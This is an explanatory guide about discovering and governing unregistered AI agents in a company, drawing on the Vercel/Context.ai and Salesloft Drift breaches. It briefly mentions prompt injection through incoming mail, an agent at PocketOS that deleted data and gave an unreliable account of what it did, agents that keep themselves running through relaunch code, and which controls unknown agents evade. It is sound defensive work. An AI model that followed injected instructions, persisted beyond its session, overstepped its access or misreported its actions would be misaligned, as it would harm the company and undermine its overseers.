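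The graph can also be incomplete, because information can move without any change in permissions. *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) gives the example of a person who sees a document he has no authority to read. Bishop gave such transfers their own rules and drew them as dashed lines, with solid lines for rights. Two of his rules cover most of what Ruth needs. Information can pass from one party to another if the first can write to a place the second can read. It can also pass through a go-between that can read from one place and write to another.

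At the forklift company, a finance workflow emails Joan a weekly list of customers who are behind on payments. Her agent can read the list, even though it has no permissions in the finance system and doesn't start the workflow. Ruth would miss this if she only followed arrows outwards from the agent, so she has to add dashed lines for incoming data. These lines also matter because incoming text can carry instructions to the agent.

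Security researchers had studied a related problem in government-style networks. Each computer had passed its own review, but the connections between computers let through data that no single system should have released. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives a fast algorithm for finding paths that leak data this way. Like Ruth's method, the algorithm depends on a complete list of the connections.

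Ruth's list of links is the weakest part of the trace. Suppose she has recorded 90% of the company's links, and each link's chance of being recorded is independent of the others. The path from tickets to production storage has three links, so the chance that she has the whole path is about 73% (0.9³). If she had recorded only 70%, it would be about 34%. One missing link hides everything beyond it, and that link could be a script on a developer's laptop that reads tickets and starts jobs, or an agent she hasn't found.

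### Whether a right can spread

Ruth's search assumes the arrows stay where they are. It is much harder to predict what an agent could reach after it or somebody else has created new accounts and passed on rights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no general method can make this prediction for every system.

Harrison and colleagues represented a system as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell listed the rights that the user or program had to the object. Commands could change the table if certain rights were already present. For instance, the owner of a file could give someone else the right to read it. They then asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't already contain it.

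The proof uses a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each user in the table stands for one cell of the tape, and the rights record the symbols on it. A particular right spreads only if the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can predict whether that will happen for every Turing machine, none can predict the spread of rights for every system.

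The proof depends on the ability to create new users, because the imitated tape has to grow. Without that ability, an algorithm can answer the question, but it probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in the analysis of systems whose commands each make only one change. The general result remains standard, and the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* presents it alongside a system for which the question is easy to answer.

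The take-grant model permits only four operations. A user can create objects and remove rights. A user with the "take" right over another can also copy any right the other has, and a user with the "grant" right can give the other any of its own. In an access graph, an arrow that means "can act as" resembles the "take" right. The time needed to check whether a right can spread grows only in proportion to the size of the graph, even with no limit on the number of new objects.

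The basic test in Snyder's *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (1980) assumes that all users cooperate perfectly. That is pessimistic for people but close to the truth for workflows, which run whenever their trigger occurs. Snyder also worked out the smallest number of parties who must act before a right can spread. Ruth could adapt this by counting the people who must act on each path. The path from Hannah's agent to production storage requires only the agent to act, so it deserves attention before a path on which two employees would first have to click something.

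Harrison and colleagues cautioned that their result rules out one algorithm for all systems, but a designer may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Ruth's search is reliable, within the limits of her records, for agents that can only use existing links. For agents that can make new links, she has to count the access they could give themselves, as she does for roles that can edit access rules. An agent that can edit workflows on a platform with 30 stored connections therefore counts as having all 30. The Hacker News describes human resources agents that create and remove accounts across a company's systems, and these would need the same treatment.

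Comparing permission lists from before and after an event won't reveal most of this. The 1976 paper includes an "indirect" read, in which one user reads a file through another who has the right to read it. The table briefly gains the right and then loses it, so it looks the same afterwards. A chain of workflows can also leave permissions unchanged, since Hannah's agent can publish the portal and still have the same two permissions.

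### Vercel and Context.ai

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed a break-in. Its security bulletin (Vercel, 2026) traces the incident to an attack on Context.ai, a small supplier whose AI tool one Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and then entered a Vercel environment. There the attacker read environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs, often including passwords and keys. Some belonged to customers, and Vercel told those customers to replace them.

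The two companies' notices agree on the general course of events, but the supplier's gives more detail about the grant. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the product as its AI Office Suite, released in June 2025 for individual users. The suite let AI agents act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel was not a customer and that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee make the grant. Context.ai has an obvious interest in placing part of the responsibility on Vercel, and Vercel's bulletin doesn't mention those settings.

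Neither company has said whether Vercel's security staff knew about the tool. An employee signed up individually, with no company contract and apparently no administrator's approval, which fits the pattern of an unknown agent. But the application may also have been on a list without anyone having judged it dangerous. The incident shows that access granted by one employee can open a path into a company's systems, but it doesn't show whether a register would have closed that path.

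The agents in the suite had no reported role in the attack. They needed tokens to act for their users, and the attacker apparently stole those tokens from Context.ai. The attack path runs from Context.ai's servers to the employee's Workspace account, then to the Vercel account, the internal environment and the customers' keys. Neither notice explains how the attacker got from the token to full control of the Workspace account.

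Reports by other companies suggest further access routes. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Hudson Rock found that malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer in February 2026 and stole passwords, and suggested that this may have started the whole chain. The same article mentions a Context.ai browser extension with a separate grant to read Google Drive files. An administrator who removed only the first application would have missed the extension.

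Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud account in March, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the consumer product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Vercel wasn't a business customer of Context.ai, so it couldn't count on a warning. In a case like this, the company's own list of OAuth grants may be the only record that connects it to the supplier. Vercel later published the application's identifier so that other administrators could search their lists for it, and estimated that the wider attack on the application could affect hundreds of users in many organisations.

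A defence at the end of the path worked without Vercel needing to know about the tool. Customers can mark an environment variable as sensitive, which prevents anyone from reading it back. The variables the attacker read were not marked sensitive, and Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read any that were. According to The Hacker News, Vercel has since made "sensitive" the default for new variables. Requiring an administrator to approve broad grants would have blocked the path at the start, but such a rule covers only grants made after it takes effect.

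### The Salesloft Drift tokens

A larger theft in 2025 followed a similar path through Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their public websites. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns Drift, which The Record describes as typically connected to customer data in Salesforce. Most companies had chosen Drift deliberately and almost certainly knew it was on their home page, but nobody has published how many had recorded its permissions.

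Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to company findings quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

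Salesloft first warned customers on 20 August, when it asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. This would cancel the old tokens, but Salesloft did not tell customers that the tokens had been stolen (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google issued a warning on 26 August. Two days later, an update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the warning to every token stored in or connected to Drift, including some for email.

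A customer that responded to the first notice within an hour would still have been two days too late to prevent the thefts for which Google had given dates. Knowing about Drift could therefore help a company limit the consequences, but not prevent the initial loss. A security team with Drift on its register could cancel the tokens at once and, after the update of 28 August, look up every other system that Drift could reach. A team that had recorded only the Salesforce connection would have had to search for the others while attackers might still have been using them.

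Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, used Drift to let visitors to its site contact it, according to Neowin's *Cloudflare joins growing list of companies hit by Salesloft AI breach*. Attackers copied Cloudflare's support cases. The company accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, searched the stolen data, and found 104 tokens for its own services. It saw no suspicious activity involving them but replaced them all.

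Customers sometimes paste tokens into support cases when they ask for help. A graph of permissions would show that Drift could read support cases, but it wouldn't show that a case contained a token for another system. To find these links, Ruth would have to search the text that each agent can read, including the tickets on Hannah's support desk.

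## Bringing a found agent under control and testing the result

Ruth knows that Joan's agent exists, that it signs in to the database with the billing program's password, and that it can trigger invoices. She wants to keep it because it saves Joan several hours every Monday. Bringing it under control takes nine steps: save the logs, decide whether to stop the agent now, name an owner, state its purpose, give it its own identity, replace its borrowed credentials, cut its permissions to what the task needs, set approval triggers, and set a review date. This order avoids some damage. For example, uninstalling an agent can erase the record of what it did, and cutting a shared account's permissions would break the other programs that still use it.

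### Saving the logs and deciding whether to stop

Ruth first copies the OAuth grant, the mail service's log and the database's sign-in log. She does this before phoning Joan, who might uninstall the agent out of embarrassment. Then, with Joan's help, she copies the agent's settings and history from the laptop. She keeps the copies where the agent has no write access, as the Australian Signals Directorate recommends for logs generally, because Joan's agent can delete mail, including messages it has sent. The agent's own account of what it did would be quicker to get but weak evidence, as it was at PocketOS.

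Ruth also has to choose how far back to copy the logs. Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March 2025, but Google didn't warn about the stolen tokens until 26 August. An investigator at Salesloft with 90 days of logs on that date would have seen nothing from before 28 May. Longer logs cost more to store and contain more personal data, so Ruth copies only the record of who did what and when, and leaves the text of the emails in Joan's mailbox. If she later suspects that a message contained hidden instructions, she can check it only if the agent hasn't deleted it.

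Whether to stop the agent now depends on what irreversible actions it could take today and who relies on it. Joan's agent reads mail from strangers and can change every customer's bank details, so leaving it alone is too dangerous. Stopping it completely would leave Joan doing its work herself on Mondays. Ruth instead asks the database administrator to let the service account log in only from the billing server. The agent immediately loses access to the database but can still draft replies, and the nightly billing run continues. A colleague in sales operations who loads figures from a laptop also loses access and phones to complain within the hour. The restriction also blocks any other unknown agent using the same password from a laptop.

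To stop the agent completely, Ruth would have to do more than close the program. Microsoft advises having a fast way to shut an agent down that invalidates its credentials and tokens. In October 2026, three US agencies published practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include finding and restricting the ways an agent could stay active, such as code that relaunches it. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but companies that use agents can apply them too. On Joan's laptop, Ruth would remove the entry that launches the agent when Windows starts, revoke the mail token and look for scheduled tasks the agent had created.

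### An owner and a purpose

Ruth records Joan as the agent's owner because Joan knows what it is for. Joan's manager, Alan Briggs, approves anything the agent may not do alone, because Joan would be judging work done on her own behalf. Alan has to spend some time on this and learn what the agent does. The register also needs a deputy for each of them, since an agent can still be running after its owner leaves the company.

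Some of the 85 agents have no obvious owner. Ruth can leave such an agent running, with nobody to answer questions about it, or disable it and see who complains. She gives two weeks' notice in the staff chat, then disables the agent without deleting it so that she can restore it in minutes. She keeps disabled agents for a year because nobody may miss one that runs once a quarter until the day it should have run.

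The purpose should be specific enough to rule things out. "Helps with customer accounts" would permit almost anything. For Joan's agent, Ruth writes: "Reads renewal emails sent to Joan Petrie, looks up the contracts of her customers, saves draft replies, and enters a new renewal date once the customer has agreed." Joan must then ask for a change whenever she wants the agent to do something new. Microsoft says that otherwise teams tend to give an agent a broad read-only role, then decide it should also fix the problems it finds, and grant more access than they intended instead of reconsidering the role. It recommends fresh approval whenever the work changes materially.

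### Its own identity, and the end of the borrowed password

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers build each agent as a separate principal with its own keys or certificates. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, adds that an agent's identity should be bound to that of the user or system operating it, so that log entries can be traced to someone.

Ruth can give Joan's agent its own database account or let it act for Joan through delegation. Delegation would automatically limit the agent to Joan's customers, but the company's database can't yet read a token that names two parties. A separate account is available now, but it relies on a list of 60 customers that somebody must update whenever a customer changes account manager. Otherwise, the agent will keep access to customers Joan has lost and lack access to those she has gained.

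The agent also runs on Joan's laptop, where it can open any file she can. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where the agent can reach only what somebody has allowed. Joan would then have to put attachments into a shared folder before the agent could read them.

Next Ruth replaces the service account's password. If she changes it immediately, any program that uses it without her knowledge will fail, perhaps on a night when the company sends invoices. Until she changes it, Joan and her colleague still know a working password, and the agent's settings file still contains it. She can take some time because the account is now restricted to the billing server and the password is useless anywhere else. She watches the account's sign-ins for 35 days, long enough to see every monthly job, and finds a month-end report on the same server that nobody had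 mentioned. She gives the report its own account, changes the password and tells only the billing team. Microsoft's warning about shared secrets applies here, because when several programs use one password, revoking it is slow and it is hard to tell which program did what.

In the mail service, Ruth replaces Joan's original grant with one that allows reading and saving drafts but not sending or deleting. Joan then has to press "send" herself, which she was already supposed to do after checking each draft.

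### Cutting permissions from logged use

The company's sales assistant, which has 46 rights and needs three, is a better example for the next step, cutting permissions. A common method is to keep the rights the agent has used, according to the log, and remove the rest. This is quick, and nobody has to guess what the model will do, but the result depends on how many days of log Ruth uses.

A short log misses rare tasks. If the assistant prepares a summary once every 91 days, a 30-day log has a 33% chance of including it (30 / 91), and if the log misses it, Ruth will remove a right that the next summary needs. A long log has the opposite fault, because every right the agent has used by accident counts as needed. Suppose that each of the assistant's 43 surplus rights has a 1% chance of being used in any month, perhaps because the model picks the wrong table. After m months, the expected number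 of surplus rights in the log is

43 × (1 − 0.99ᵐ)

| Length of log | Chance of including a quarterly task | Chance of including a yearly task | Surplus rights kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 8% | 0.4 |
| 90 days | 99% | 25% | 1.3 |
| 365 days | 100% | 100% | 4.9 |

No log length is right for both problems. The unneeded rights kept because they appear in a log may also be the most harmful ones. If the model once read payroll to explain the Leeds depot's budget, the log will include that access, and a rule that keeps every used right would keep access to payroll.

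Ruth therefore compares the log with the stated purpose.

| | Within the purpose | Outside the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | Keep | Remove, and ask the owner why the agent used it |
| Not in the log | Grant for a few hours when the owner asks | Remove |

The bottom-left cell covers rare tasks, for which the agent gets extra access only when it needs it. Security staff call this just-in-time access, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for privileged or high-impact actions. Microsoft suggests giving the agent a small permanent role and short periods of extra access that end automatically. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. Just-in-time access can delay work, so if the yearly summary falls due on a Sunday and the owner is away, it will be late.

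A shared account's log mixes several users together, so to work out what Joan's agent needed, Ruth has to separate the service account's entries by the computer that made each request. Logs may also lack detail. If the log records only "read customer table", she can't tell whether the agent needed 60 customers' records or all 18,000.

Before enforcing the smaller set of rights, she has the database log the requests it would have refused over two weeks. This extends the risk by two weeks, but lets her fix mistakes before they stop anybody's work. Joan's agent can then change 60 fields in the database instead of 540,000. It can still trigger an invoice by changing a date, but only to Joan's 60 customers.

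### Choosing what needs approval

Removing access the agent doesn't need for its job comes before adding human approval, because actions outside that job don't need an approver. If Joan's agent can't change bank details, Alan never has to decide whether to allow it. Approval is for actions that are part of the agent's job but could still do serious harm.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. One way to turn that into a decision is to compare the loss that a review prevents with the cost of the review. Approval is worth its cost if

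p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that a requested action is wrong, d is the share of wrong requests the reviewer catches, H is the cost of a wrong action after any attempt to undo it, and c is the cost of one review. Suppose 2% of requests are wrong, the reviewer catches half of those, and two minutes of the reviewer's time cost £1. Then H has to exceed £100 (1 / (0.02 × 0.5)). A wrong renewal date that leads to a corrected invoice and an apology probably costs less than that, but a payment to a fraudster costs far more.

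Making an action reversible reduces H, so it can be better than asking someone to approve it. When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, it reduced H without taking up any of a reviewer's time.

The formula fails when somebody is trying to cause the error, because the 2% describes ordinary mistakes. An attacker who can put instructions into an agent's mail will choose the most damaging action available, so Ruth considers the worst outcome instead of the average for any agent that reads text from strangers. Her inputs are also guesses at first, though she can replace p and d with measurements after a few months.

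The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests a middle level of approval, in which several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. High-stakes actions would need approval from both the agents and a human. This saves people's time, but agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake or accept the same hidden instruction, so approval from three agents is less reliable than approval from three independent reviewers.

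### What two hundred requests a day do to a reviewer

Meera Shah approves requests for all the agents in the company's register and receives 200 a day. At two minutes each, they take 6 hours 40 minutes, which leaves 50 minutes of a seven-and-a-half-hour day for everything else. If the requests arrive at random through the day, each waits about eight minutes on average before she opens it. With 100 requests a day, the average wait would be under a minute. The wait grows much faster than the number of requests because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a rush.

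Colleagues whose agents are waiting will ask the reviewer to hurry. At 15 seconds each, she would finish a day's 200 requests in 50 minutes, but she would catch fewer errors. If 2% of requests are wrong, she receives 20 wrong ones in a five-day week. If the share she catches fell from half to a tenth, she would stop two instead of ten.

NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with attacks in which criminals flood a user's phone with sign-in requests until the user accepts one. It argues that agents that ask too often train people to click "allow" so that the work can continue. NIST bases this warning on the comparison and doesn't report how often people approve agents' requests without reading them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, warned of "consent exhaustion" at an industry conference in autumn 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence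 will form the basis of AI agents*.

Meera's approval rate alone doesn't show how many errors she catches. If she approves 98% of requests and 98% are correct, she may be catching every error or none. Ruth can find out by adding false requests to the queue, such as a refund to the wrong customer. The system discards these even if Meera approves them. If Ruth adds 50 over three months and Meera rejects 35, she catches about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 83%. Meera should know that the company does this, though not which requests are false, and some reviewers will resent it even when they have been told.

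Government officials disagree about how much human review is practical. At an event in October 2026 covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep somebody involved at every step with fewer staff and limited contract support. He preferred restricted privileges, continuous monitoring and agents that report back. The arithmetic supports his approach for routine work, but it gives a person no chance to prevent a harmful action that takes seconds, such as the PocketOS deletion.

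Applying the £100 threshold to Meera's queue gives a result between the two positions.

| Request | Number a day | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Emails to customers that quote no price | 106 | No approval; Meera reads a few each week |
| File deletions | 44 | No approval; the archive keeps files for 30 days |
| Emails that quote a price | 24 | Approval |
| Routine changes to customer records | 20 | No approval; the owner gets a daily list and can undo them |
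| Payments and changes of bank details | 6 | Approval |

She now has 30 requests, which take an hour at two minutes each. She could spend five minutes on each of the six payments and still finish in 78 minutes (24 × 2 + 6 × 5).

NIST mentions another way to reduce the number of requests, the "flight plan", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. If an agent has 20 similar changes to make, the reviewer can read one list instead of opening 20 requests. The system should reject any action that isn't on the list, or the approval would cover changes the reviewer never saw. NIST also cautions that an agent's requests for human input could be used to obtain passwords, so Meera's approval screen never includes a password field.

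### A date for review

Most agents in the register lose their access on a set date unless their owners renew it, because busy owners ignore reminders. Some useful agents will stop because an owner was on holiday. Ruth accepts this except for the few agents whose loss would halt a whole department. The owners of those agents get a reminder and a phone call instead of an expiry date.

If each review takes 45 minutes, reviewing all 85 agents every quarter would take 255 hours a year. Ruth reviews the 20 with the most reachable access quarterly and the other 65 once a year, which takes about 109 hours. She reviews an agent sooner if its purpose or connections change, or if someone attaches a new workflow to a system it can write to. At each review, she again compares the agent's log with its purpose and traces its indirect access.

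### Limits on agents nobody has found

The nine steps don't address the roughly 75 agents that Ruth thinks she hasn't found. For those, she needs default rules that apply to everyone, whether or not she knows about a particular agent.

Ruth's most direct option is to require administrator consent for new OAuth grants. When an employee clicks "accept", the mail service holds the grant and sends it to an administrator, who can ask what the application does. If employees connect 15 new applications a week and each takes ten minutes to check, this takes two and a half hours. Limiting the rule to applications that want to send mail, delete mail or read a whole mailbox might reduce this to four a week, or 40 minutes. The rule doesn't affect existing grants, so Ruth also has to review those. If approvals take a fortnight, the rule could make matters worse, because an impatient employee can give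 an agent a password instead. NIST similarly says that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an unnoticed agent or a thief can use a token. They help less if the agent can renew the token automatically, as many applications can. Their main benefit is that access ends soon after somebody refuses a renewal. NIST also recommends tying a token to a key held by the program it was issued to, so that a thief can't use the token without also stealing the key. The US government's final guidance on protecting tokens, published in September 2026, covers lifetimes, revocation and logging, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). It deals mainly with digitally signed tokens, so it doesn't cover a password like the billing program's.

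For passwords, the equivalent is a vault, a program that stores each service account's password, changes it every day and gives the current one only to the software that needs it. With a vault, the password Joan's colleague gave her would have stopped working the next morning. But every program that uses a service account would first need to be modified to request its password from the vault, and some older programs can't be modified this way.

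The last default is approval in the system acted upon, which catches agents regardless of whether anyone has registered them.

| Default | Unknown agents it limits | Unknown agents it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator consent | Those connecting to mail or files through a new grant | Those with old grants, passwords or a user's session |
| Short-lived tokens | Those whose renewal somebody refuses | Those that can keep renewing |
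| Daily password changes | Those using a copied service account password | Those running where the vault delivers the password |
| Approval in the target system | All that attempt the protected action there | Those that reach the same result another way |

Colin's agent gets past the first three because it works in his browser after he has signed in. Only the second signature on large payments affects it.

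### What official guidance and identity products cover

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their advice for organisations that build or adopt agents deliberately. Besides the identity and approval measures above, they recommend replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, requiring fresh proof of identity before every privileged call, and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. They also recommend expanding an agent's access and independence in stages, and using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Joan's agent with its old password would not have met that last condition, and even the reduced version handles customers' contracts.

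The guidance's most useful recommendation for unknown agents is to compare the register periodically with the agents actually running. It doesn't explain how to list the running agents. Compiling that list took Ruth a month and gave her an estimate. The guidance's scenarios are hypothetical, so it doesn't measure how much any of these controls reduces harm.

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions. They ask what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last or exist for one task only, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how to connect its identity to the person who gave an approval, how to make its logs tamper-proof, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded.

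The paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first stage and concentrates on company uses where "greater control and visibility can be maintained". Joan's agent fits neither description, because it ran inside the company without the company's control. None of the paper's questions covers how to find an agent that nobody has listed. Its question about how companies might identify agents concerns what an identity should consist of, and assumes that somebody has decided to give the agent one.

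The paper drew more than 600 responses. NIST followed it with the August blog post, a summary of the comments and, on 27 October, ten design principles, published on the same blog in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating each agent as an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also cover consumer uses, which the concept paper had left for later. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet all ten. It plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples from its laboratory, but the project is at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a session listed for 10 November, still described the guide as planned, and the NCCoE lists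 the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with no closing date.

Software companies have moved faster, and NIST notes that many vendors are building registries, credentials and delegation for agents. Microsoft's sign-in service, for instance, can hold an identity for each agent, which administrators can restrict or disable. Such a product can list only the agents that someone has created an identity for. Joan's agent would appear only as an ordinary application, because it was granted access to mail. Colin's agent and the sales assistant's database account would not appear at all.

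AWS's gateway likewise has no record of agents that bypass it. Either product would help Ruth more with managing the 85 agents she has found than with finding the other 75.

### Planting a test agent

Ruth's managers want to know whether these measures work. The simplest test is to have someone outside her team plant a harmless, unregistered agent, then record how many days her team takes to find it, which approval steps it encounters and which systems it can reach.

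The test agent has to resemble a real one without being able to do real damage. Priya Nair and a developer build it, and the head of IT has a written description of it, a stop button and the date the test ends. It uses a real model, because a fixed script would leave different evidence. It reads only a mailbox that receives no outside mail, so outsiders can't give it instructions. Its targets are an invented customer, a folder of worthless files and a payment of £6,000 from one company account to another. Staff who might approve its requests don't know about the test, but the finance director does, in case somebody reports a fraud.

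Testing with one planted agent gives results only for that kind of agent, so the testers build six and leave them running for 60 days. Each agent tries the same four operations, if it can reach them: changing the invented customer's bank details, making the payment, deleting the folder and publishing a test page on the website. The results here are invented.

| How the test agent works | Days until found | Operations reached | Approvals met |
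|---|---|---|---|
| Mail application with a new OAuth grant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Known product on a laptop | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Workflow on the automation platform | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Script in a developer's cloud account | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent in an employee's browser | Not found | 2 | 1 |
| Script that runs for five seconds a day | Not found | 1 | 0 |

Ruth's team found four of the six agents, in just over nine days on average. That average makes the team look faster than it was, because it leaves out the two agents still running at the end. The median for all six is 16.5 days, halfway between the third and fourth results, and it doesn't depend on when the team would have found the other two.

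The agents together reached nine operations, three of which required approval. The six without approval are a more urgent problem than the search times. On the automation platform, for example, the test agent changed the fictional customer's bank details through a connection that a colleague had set up two years earlier. Ruth's diagram of the links between systems had omitted that connection, so she adds it and then checks what else uses it.

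She also disables each agent after the test and measures how long it keeps working, because Microsoft recommends practising revocation the way a company tests its other software. The mail application stops within the hour, when its token expires. The cloud script keeps running for two days because it had a second key that nobody had recorded.

Finding all six planted agents next year wouldn't rule out that the team misses nearly four in ten. If the chance of finding each agent were only 61%, the team would still find all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). To rule out, with 95% confidence, that it misses more than 5%, the team would have to find 59 out of 59. Even that result would apply only to agents like the planted ones. Priya and the developer can plant only the kinds they have thought of, and Ruth's team may search harder when it suspects a test.

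A good result on approvals is just as narrow. If every planted agent's £6,000 payment is held for a second signature, the rule works for that amount and for the accounts the agents used. It may fail for another account, or if an agent splits the sum into two payments of £3,000. The test also doesn't prove that the approver checked the payment. Anita might sign because Colin's name is on it.

The systems an agent reached during the test are the minimum it could reach, because it tried only four operations and may have had access to many more. If a planted agent reaches nothing, the test shows only that the routes it tried were closed on those days. Tom could reopen one the following week by adding a trigger to a workflow, without changing anyone's permissions.
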